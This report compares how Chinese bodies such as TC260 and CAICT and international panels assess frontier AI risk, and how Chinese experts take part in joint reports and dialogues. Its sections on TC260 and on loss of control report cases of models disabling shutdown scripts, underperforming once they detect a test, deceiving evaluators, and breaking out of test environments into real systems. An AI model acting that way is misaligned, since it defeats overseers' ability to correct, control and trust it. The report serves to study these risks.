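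Version 3.0 addresses the same mix of audiences. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, and the drafters included a technical centre of CAC. It again has an English text.

**CBRN misuse.** Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that Version 1.0 of the framework, from September 2024, already mentioned that AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0, a year later, warned in more detail of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, "loss of control" means that people lose control of the knowledge, not of the AI. TC260 thought extremists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a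 model looks up documents before it answers. One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which would do little against a model that can look the material up later.

The opening principles of version 3.0 call for research into agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks and for prompt action against risks to human survival. Other parts of the government have been more selective. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 described risks from AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggests the white paper's drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted.

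**Loss of control.** In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Its countermeasures included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix said humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

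TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also deals with the present. Among the inherent risks of models, it lists taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports, in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, others deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and some broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example fits the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape their control.

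**Open-weight models.** Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposed was to assess the spread of flaws more carefully, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

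Version 3.0 compares open and closed models. TC260 writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, it writes, the company alone decides on the safeguards, outsiders can hardly check them, and users cannot adjust them. The point about open models agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's warning about open release. The point about closed models is closer to the Chinese industry's case for openness, and there is some evidence for it. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models had proved less useful. The weaknesses of closed models are less serious, however, because the company can still repair the safeguards after release.

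TC260 grades risks differently from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* sets out five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three criteria. They suit a regulator deciding how closely to supervise a hospital's chatbot, but are harder to apply to an open-weight model, which may have few users and still greatly help one of them build a weapon.

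The framework also covers much more than a foreign frontier assessment does. Version 3.0 includes robots that injure people, for instance, and counts export controls by "certain countries" as a supply-chain risk. Both fit the broad Chinese concept of *anquan*, but export controls would be awkward to include in a joint assessment with the United States.

### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, made the most systematic comparison of what China and the United States write about AI risks. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

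Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or governance approach it discussed. They used an adapted version of AGORA, a classification developed at Georgetown University, and collected 430 quotations. For each topic, two authors then independently judged how far the two countries overlapped, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement alongside important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The team did not calculate how consistently the researchers applied the labels, so another team might have labelled some passages differently.

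The strong overlaps have little to do with frontier risk. They cover two risks: unreliable systems and too little information for users about how systems work. They also cover two governance measures: using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, experts and the public together.

Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate agreement between China and the United States on dangerous capabilities, robustness, bias, explainability and cybersecurity. Agreement was also moderate on several tools that assessors would use, including model evaluations, adversarial testing and external audits. Within dangerous capabilities, agreement was fairly strong on CBRN weapons and there was some on cyber skills, but persuasion and self-replication were mostly American concerns. Theft of model weights was a concern in both countries. Risk assessment, the work of identifying and estimating possible harms, was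 among the areas of weak agreement, along with privacy and legal liability.

These results are a useful guide to vocabulary but a less reliable one to policy in late 2026. The analysis ended in June 2024, before TC260 had published any version of its framework, so the study probably understates the attention that Chinese bodies now give to CBRN misuse and loss of control. American policy has also changed. Official executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, including prominently President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

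The documents also can't show what anyone does. Companies may not thoroughly carry out the adversarial testing that a standard requires, and they may run tests they never write about. The authors acknowledge that their method may miss how policies work in practice. They add that a topic with common ground isn't necessarily the most valuable one to discuss.

### Loss of control in three assessments

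Comparing three assessments of the same risk makes the differences clearer. The third is the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues.

| | CAICT | TC260, version 3.0 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term covers | Mainly a future AGI that may be self-aware | Agents that break rules today, and AI that escapes human control later | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain |
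| Evidence | Shutdown refusal, blackmail and evasion of tests in experiments | Similar behaviour, plus break-ins to real systems | Published research on similar behaviour and on the capabilities that escape would require |
| How pressing | Medium-low priority | A "prominent" risk in the case of agents | No ranking; experts disagree widely on likelihood |
| Response | Long-term monitoring and technical preparation | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No policy recommendations |

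CAICT, TC260, and Bengio and colleagues draw on similar evidence. All three mention models that behave differently when they notice a test, and CAICT and TC260 also mention models that refuse to shut down. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2026 were not yet capable enough for a full loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways. CAICT's "low near-term likelihood" is close to that view.

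The assessors disagree mostly about what to do with this evidence. Bengio and colleagues only describe it, while CAICT turned it into a priority for companies. TC260 treats misbehaving agents as a present risk and an AI that escapes human control as a later one, which makes it possible to act on the first without settling the argument about the second.

Chinese regulators seem to be moving in TC260's direction. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in May 2026 CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their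 test environments and attack real systems.

Events in 2026 also undermined two of the judgements behind CAICT's ranking. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August, so the problem is not confined to American models. Neither case was a permanent loss of control, but anyone applying CAICT's method to AI agents at the end of 2026 would have to score them higher on both likelihood and maturity than CAICT scored AGI a year earlier.

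### Do Chinese tests mostly check legal compliance?

In its November 2025 report, CAICT claimed that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but cover different subjects. It wrote that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT's own work partly supports this. Its main safety benchmark, developed with more than 30 organisations, has over a million test items under three headings: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that an early version tested for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

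This classification affects what the test can reveal. A content test checks whether the model says something forbidden, while the usual foreign test checks how much the model would help someone build a working weapon. A model could pass the content test by refusing every question that names a banned chemical, but fail the foreign test by explaining how to make the chemical in small, innocent-looking steps. Another model might fail the content test by repeating a fact from a school textbook that is no use to an attacker.

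But the claim doesn't hold for all Chinese testing, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven areas, PACEbench and Concordia AI's platform all focus on frontier risks. CAICT doesn't fully fit its own description either. Its coding tests measured how often a beginner could obtain attack code, and the 2025 revision of its benchmark added a "frontier" dimension. On the foreign side, CAICT's January report itself describes Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that covers transparency and fairness.

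The claim fits tests that help companies satisfy Chinese regulators much better than it fits tests by research institutes. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, made roughly this point to Reuters in September 2026, when he said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Tse has worked for years to bring the two sides together, so he may be inclined to see agreement, but the evidence on loss of control supports his view.

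Even where experts agree, their numbers are not yet comparable. CAICT complains that results from different institutions are hard to compare because the industry has no common test methods, data standards or metrics. To check CAICT's figure of 32.7 per cent, for example, a British tester would need the prompts, CAICT's definition of a non-expert, and its rule for deciding whether attack code works.

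## How do Chinese scientists take part in shared scientific reports on AI risk?

Scientists can write a joint report on AI risk even when their own test results aren't comparable, because most of the work is reading published research and agreeing on what it establishes. Chinese scientists have contributed to three such reports: the International AI Safety Report, the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel, and a report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. They took part as experts, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government approved any of the texts.

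### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the report's first edition, which was published in full in January 2025. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The second edition, published in February 2026, kept the same basic arrangement.

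For the second edition, outside specialists first reviewed early drafts in their own subjects. The writers then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers considered the comments and used them where appropriate, but had full discretion over the content.

Under the 2024 rules, the advisory panel meets at least twice for each report. The chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus, and if they can't, the chair decides. Members see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

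A Chinese nominee, like any other country's, can change the text by persuasion. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland had objected to how early drafts dealt with human rights, and that later versions addressed the objection. An Irish AI ethicist, Susan Leavy, also joined the core writing group.

Britain provides the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to continue until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the report. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. In 2026 its staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Bengio decides the wording, so running the secretariat doesn't give Britain control over the findings. But Britain's role may make the report less attractive to Beijing than one from the United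 Nations.

### Zeng Yi's seat and the other Chinese contributors

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's nominee to the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, according to the report's July 2025 membership list. He can see drafts, argue for changes and put a dissenting view on record, but he can't block a finding or choose the writers. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

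China's nomination of Zeng shows that it wanted a place on the panel, but it is weak evidence that Chinese officials agree with the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Some countries nominated officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Zeng is a research scientist, so his comments are probably weaker evidence of his government's position than theirs. If the report concludes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, a foreign diplomat can't tell a Chinese counterpart that Beijing has accepted that conclusion.

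The 2026 edition names three other contributors at Chinese institutions:

- Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in the writing group
- Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser
- Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser

With Zeng, that makes four people among the more than 100 experts involved. Ng was the only one of the 33 writers listed under the chair who worked at a Chinese institution, and Yao and Zhang were two of the 24 senior advisers. The chair appoints writers and senior advisers, so none of these three represented China. Chinese scientists therefore had several chances to correct the report but a small part in drafting it.

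Chinese companies had no visible part in the 2026 edition. The 18 companies that reviewed it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. No Chinese organisation is listed among the civil society reviewers either. It is unclear whether the secretariat invited any. The absence of Chinese companies matters because they see misuse on their own services that outsiders cannot.

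The 2026 edition names China as a nominating country but not the United States, which was on the membership list in July 2025. That change is a better indication of which governments support the report than the number of Chinese contributors is.

The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact to focus on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the new United Nations panel's work. The narrower scope makes the report more useful for frontier AI risk assessment, but it leaves the gap between rich and poor countries, which China's delegation raised at Bletchley, mostly to the United Nations.

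### The United Nations scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, taking account of expertise, region, gender and government nominations, and the governments in the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments don't approve what the panel writes.

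The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may have no more than two members of any nationality, and China has two, as do the United States and Germany. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and directs the research laboratory ZJ Lab. Song Haitao is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests frontier models. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes Wang's background as cloud computing and its industrial uses, and Song's as combining innovation with policy and industry. Going by these descriptions, neither specializes in testing models for dangerous capabilities.

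Wang and Song are full members and share authorship with the other 38. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, does not attribute individual passages to them. According to its disclaimer, members serve in a personal capacity and the text represents a broad consensus, which no member has to endorse in every detail. Their membership connects Wang and Song to the main findings more closely than an advisory seat connects Zeng to Bengio's report, but it does not connect the Chinese government to those findings.

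The panel covers many topics besides severe risks, including education, jobs, human rights and unequal access to AI. In its executive summary, it warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that AI could let novices carry out harmful acts in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and another is that people could lose control of AI systems. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

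As evidence, the panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It adds that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. CAICT cited similar findings in January, as did TC260 in September. The summary doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and according to Fudan's account, the panel thought there were gaps in the evidence on subjects including chemical and biological misuse. Military AI is outside the panel's mandate.

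Several people had roles in both the UN report and the International AI Safety Report, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and another, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to its advisory panel. The UN report does add the agreement of a broader group, including Wang, Song and a Russian member.

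### How independent is the UN panel?

A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had no good way to judge whether states or companies had influenced the panel. Governments appoint its members, and it publishes on a political calendar it does not control, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its secretariat is in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter the text.

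Tucker and colleagues objected that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it does not publish members' declarations of interests. They also objected that the panel criticised companies for assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers, and that it didn't explain why it gave frontier and catastrophic risks so much attention. They noted that these subjects match the research interests of some prominent members, but stressed that none of this shows the panel has been captured. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea.

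The best answer to the question about filtering is that no government can strike out a sentence it dislikes if the panel follows its rules. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, but this doesn't let outsiders check for conflicts. The rules also don't explain how the panel settles disagreements.

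The remaining concern about China is that the state could influence the report through its Chinese members. Wang and Song run institutions in a country where the state supervises research, and they might hesitate to sign something that would embarrass officials. There is no evidence that either of them softened the report, and the executive summary includes a warning that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", which is some evidence that they didn't. It isn't conclusive, because the warning also applies to American companies and the disclaimer would let any member privately disagree with it.

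Fudan University's commentary praises the report's "unity and cohesion", but Tucker and colleagues see the same consensus as the panel hiding disagreements that it was supposed to document. Tucker and colleagues have the better argument, at least for risk assessment. If some members think current agents could soon escape control and others think this is decades away, a policymaker needs to know about the disagreement and the reasons for it, and a compromise sentence about "challenges" would not help.

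Fudan presents Wang and Song's participation as a sign of China's active engagement in UN governance. This describes the politics reasonably well, but it shows how easily people forget that members serve in a personal capacity.

### The World Internet Conference reports

The World Internet Conference (WIC) holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. According to AI Safety in China, CAC organises the summit, and the WIC's founders include CNCERT, Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, a global association of mobile operators. A WIC committee released a report on AI safety on 8 November 2025. Its two leaders, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, presented it together, according to China Daily (2025).

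*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang Zhengqi and colleagues, lists contributors from many of the Chinese bodies a foreign assessor would want to hear from, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan also contributed. Foreign contributors came from institutions such as the University of Southampton, the Technical University of Munich and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. But all 14 people in the writing group worked for Chinese research institutions or for the WIC. This is roughly the reverse of the International AI Safety Report, where foreigners do nearly all the drafting and Chinese experts comment.

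Zeng and colleagues also recommend policies, which the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel avoid. They want a system for AI safety centred on the United Nations, and object that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. AI Safety in China picks out three proposals:

- Countries would agree on uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict AI in sensitive areas such as CBRN weapons and missiles.
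- They would share testing tools and platforms, and warn each other early.
- They would prepare emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, which could include suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the deployment of a model.

The third proposal goes further than anything China signed at Bletchley. This summary doesn't specify who would decide whether a risk was catastrophic, which would be the hardest part to negotiate.

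The report is weaker as a summary of evidence. Zeng and colleagues use data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to show that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60 per cent involve matters such as digital security, privacy and transparency. The total depends partly on how many incidents people notice and record, and it is little help in estimating the chance of a frontier model causing a catastrophe. The report also repeats familiar Chinese diplomatic positions, criticising export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking and adopting the official phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind".

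These features make the report less useful as neutral science but a better guide to what Chinese institutions can say together. AI Safety in China noted that the report emphasized frontier risks much more than earlier WIC publications did, and said it could influence CAC.

Zeng's committee planned a follow-up report on frontier AI risk. On 20 March 2026 it discussed an outline in Beijing with more than 50 experts, including Xue Lan and participants from CAICT, Huawei, the OECD and UNESCO. The World Internet Conference announced that the report would examine where the world agrees and disagrees about AI risks. It said the report would be the first in an annual series, with findings released at that year's Wuzhen summit.

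It is unclear whether the report appeared; the committee may have published it quietly or postponed it. The summit ran from 2 to 5 November. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) mentions a series of documents but names only one, an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals. *烏鎮峰會發布網路發展藍皮書 陸日均Token調用量2年增逾千倍* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, covers two annual reports on internet development, which belong to a different series. Zeng did not mention the planned report in an interview with Guangming Online (2026), a Chinese state news site, during the summit. He called for countries to notify each other of safety incidents so that each would not have to suffer the same failure and invent its own defences.

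### Should governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. Scientists write its long assessments, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists check that each change fits the evidence. The table compares this with the three AI reports.

| Report | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the final text | China's part | Does it commit Beijing? |
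|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | States nominate the advisory panel; the chair appoints the writers | The chair and writers | One nominee and three other known contributors in 2026 | No |
| UN panel's preliminary report | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | The 40 members | Two members in a personal capacity | No |
| World Internet Conference report, 2025 | Not fully public | Apparently the writing group and its two leaders | Nearly all the drafting and a large share of the comments | No, but it has close links to CAC |
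| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the IPCC selects | Scientists and government delegates together | A government delegation and individual scientists | Yes, to the summary's findings |

Approval would commit Beijing to the conclusions. If its delegates had accepted the statement that an open-weight model cannot be recalled, foreign officials could use it as the starting point for talks, and Chinese regulators could cite it without first having to defend the science at home. Ministries would also have to read the text and settle disagreements among themselves. In China, the foreign ministry would probably need clearance from CAC, the industry ministry and others. No existing report on AI risk requires such clearance.

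That would take time. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, though line-by-line approval accounts for only a small part of that period. The UN panel on AI, by contrast, published its preliminary report four months after its first meeting. Even a few months of negotiation could make an AI report out of date. PACEbench's finding on cyberattacks, for example, became less reassuring within a year.

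The larger drawback is probably that the text would be less frank. China would have reason to remove the UN panel's remark about authoritarian capture, and might weaken warnings about open-weight models, which its companies release. The United States would be unlikely to accept the WIC report's criticism of export controls. Each deletion might be minor, but negotiators tend to fight hardest over the sentences that affect policy, which are often the ones readers most need.

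The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise before the UN panel existed. An advisory council could amend the report's language by a two-thirds vote, and would approve the final version by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. The initiative argued that letting the council revise the language would encourage political support. It defended the two-thirds rule by pointing to the breadth of the panel's subject and to the General Assembly, which uses the same majority for its most important questions. But a government that loses the vote has little reason to feel bound by the result, so outvoting Washington or Beijing would do little to get both to accept a finding.

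For frontier AI, the present arrangement is better for finding out what the risks are. Governments that want official agreement could negotiate a short list of conclusions after the scientists have published. The list would be vaguer than the report, but anyone could compare the two and see what the negotiators had left out.

### Do Chinese officials use the reports?

There is good evidence that people close to the Chinese government read and help write these reports, but very little evidence that officials base decisions on them.

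The WIC report provides the strongest evidence, because staff from CAICT and from China's internet registry contributed to it. The International AI Safety Report could also plausibly reach CAC through Zeng, who sits on the report's advisory panel and leads a programme at CAC's own conference. But AI Safety in China found that official accounts of the 2025 summit's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. China Daily (2025) reported that Wu Dong, CAC's chief engineer, told a forum on frontier models there that innovation must go hand in hand with responsibility. His remark is too general to show that the report influenced him.

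Fudan's commentary on the UN report is a clearer example of a Chinese university think tank using such a report. It summarises the findings for a wider audience, including those on loss of control and on models that recognise when they are being tested. It then uses the findings to make its own recommendations for more independent evaluation, common channels for reporting incidents, and stronger safeguards for open-weight models. It also welcomes the panel's recognition of Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of Chinese open-weight models. Fudan is a state university, but its recommendations do not bind any regulator.

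Chinese state media have also covered the International AI Safety Report. China Daily interviewed Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, about the 2026 edition and explained the report's origins at Bletchley. China Daily is an English-language newspaper for foreign readers, so its coverage is weak evidence that Chinese policymakers have taken up the findings.

TC260's September 2026 framework is harder to interpret. Its examples of misbehaving models resemble concerns the UN panel raised two months earlier, but TC260 attributes them to industry reports, so both bodies may have drawn on the same experiments. A Chinese standard or regulation that cited one of the international reports as the reason for a requirement would be much better evidence of influence, but there is no clear public example so far.

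## What have unofficial expert dialogues with China produced?

Since 2023, unofficial dialogues have produced five joint statements, two research agendas, and many private conversations that outsiders can't assess. The scientists who write shared reports mostly avoid telling governments what to do, but many of them also meet in person at these dialogues and agree on recommendations, such as when a developer should have to delay a model's release. The dialogues have given Chinese and foreign experts shared terms and proposals, but there is little evidence that they have changed what Chinese officials do.

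### How the International Dialogues on AI Safety work

The best-known Track 2 series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, lists the research non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners.

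The Safe AI Forum now runs the series, usually with a partner. Its partners for the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Both institutions are founders of CnAISDA. In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society in London, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host.

The participants write a statement during the meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they discussed technical risks and possible regulation on the first day and agreed on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior officials and company heads, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London group drafted and signed its statement within three days, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), by Tsinghua's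 Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese. They don't explain who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements, so a signature shows that someone accepted the text but not that they would have chosen its priorities.

The share of signatories who worked at Chinese institutions grew from four of 19 for the first statement to 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The 15 included Fu Ying and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, and two CAICT staff members. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

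### What the five statements asked for

| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse soon, and loss of control later | Registration of powerful models; independent audits; shutdown of systems that cross a red line; a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
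| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | An international body; incident reporting; early-warning thresholds; proof of safety before release |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Mandatory safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Legally required tests and delays; restricted access to dangerous capabilities; national testing capacity; screening of synthetic DNA orders |

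The requests about red lines became more specific over the first three meetings. The Oxford group asked for red lines without saying what they should be, and the Beijing group listed them. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), then described how a developer would show that its model does not cross them. It proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists, and states could require independent experts to approve it before training continued.

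No meeting has produced a test that could show whether a particular model has crossed a line. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement, which opposes AI that enables cyberattacks. Two and a half years later, his company's GLM-5.3 produced the Firefox exploits. Writing an exploit in a test is arguably different from carrying out an attack, and the signatories have no agreed method for deciding whether it crosses the line.

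The advice on open-weight models also became more practical. In 2023 the scientists wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to be able to shut down every copy of a model that crossed a red line. Such a shutdown would be nearly impossible once thousands of people had downloaded the model. The London statement instead recommends testing models before release and possibly delaying release, because it can't be undone. It also recommends filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, although it says filtering alone is not a lasting solution. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages.

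Other requests became vaguer or more modest. The Oxford group wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, while the Venice group asked only for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. The Venice group also wanted an international body whose standards countries could enforce by denying access to their markets. The London statement asks leading AI jurisdictions, the United States and China in particular, to build their own capacity to test models and to share indicators of AI-enabled attacks, without asking for a new body. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to agree to these steps, but separate national tests won't produce comparable results unless someone aligns the methods.

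The London group also made a testable prediction that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The low cost of the Firefox exploits is some evidence for this, but exploiting a browser is still far from shutting down a power grid or a hospital, which are among the attacks the statement describes.

### The Singapore Consensus

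The Singapore Consensus is about what scientists should study, whereas the International Dialogues call for government action. Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025 to identify the safety research that countries and companies could usefully share. Over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the resulting document, according to the hosts' account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They included Minlie Huang and Rongwu Xu of Tsinghua. The document divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

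Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for misuse and failures that prevention doesn't stop. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was the third lead writer. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI.

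The list of contributors is unusual because it includes people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By comparison, no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also contributed, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, but nobody from CAISI, their American counterpart, is listed.

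Several of the priorities would directly help with frontier AI risk assessment. One is to develop evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. Another is to measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and to set practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Casper and Mindermann want testers to deliberately retrain open-weight models to be harmful before release, to find out the worst a user could do with them.

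This last priority matters most for Chinese developers. But everyone contributed in an individual capacity, so an Alibaba employee's name on the document doesn't commit Alibaba to running such a test. Casper and Mindermann also describe the text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". So many competitors probably took part because it is easier to agree that a problem deserves research than to agree on what a company must do about it.

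### Meetings with Tsinghua's security centre and CnAISDA

Smaller meetings can go into more detail, but they leave less of a public record. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 series on AI and national security in 2019, with Fu Ying leading the Chinese side. The series focuses on military and security questions, so it is less directly relevant to testing commercial models than the International Dialogues.

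CISS has also worked on frontier risks with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. In July 2025 the two were among the hosts of a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI, which was also a host, covers the workshop in its *Special Edition*. Participants from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly about how a government might handle an AI emergency, but it also means that outsiders can't find out whether anyone changed their mind.

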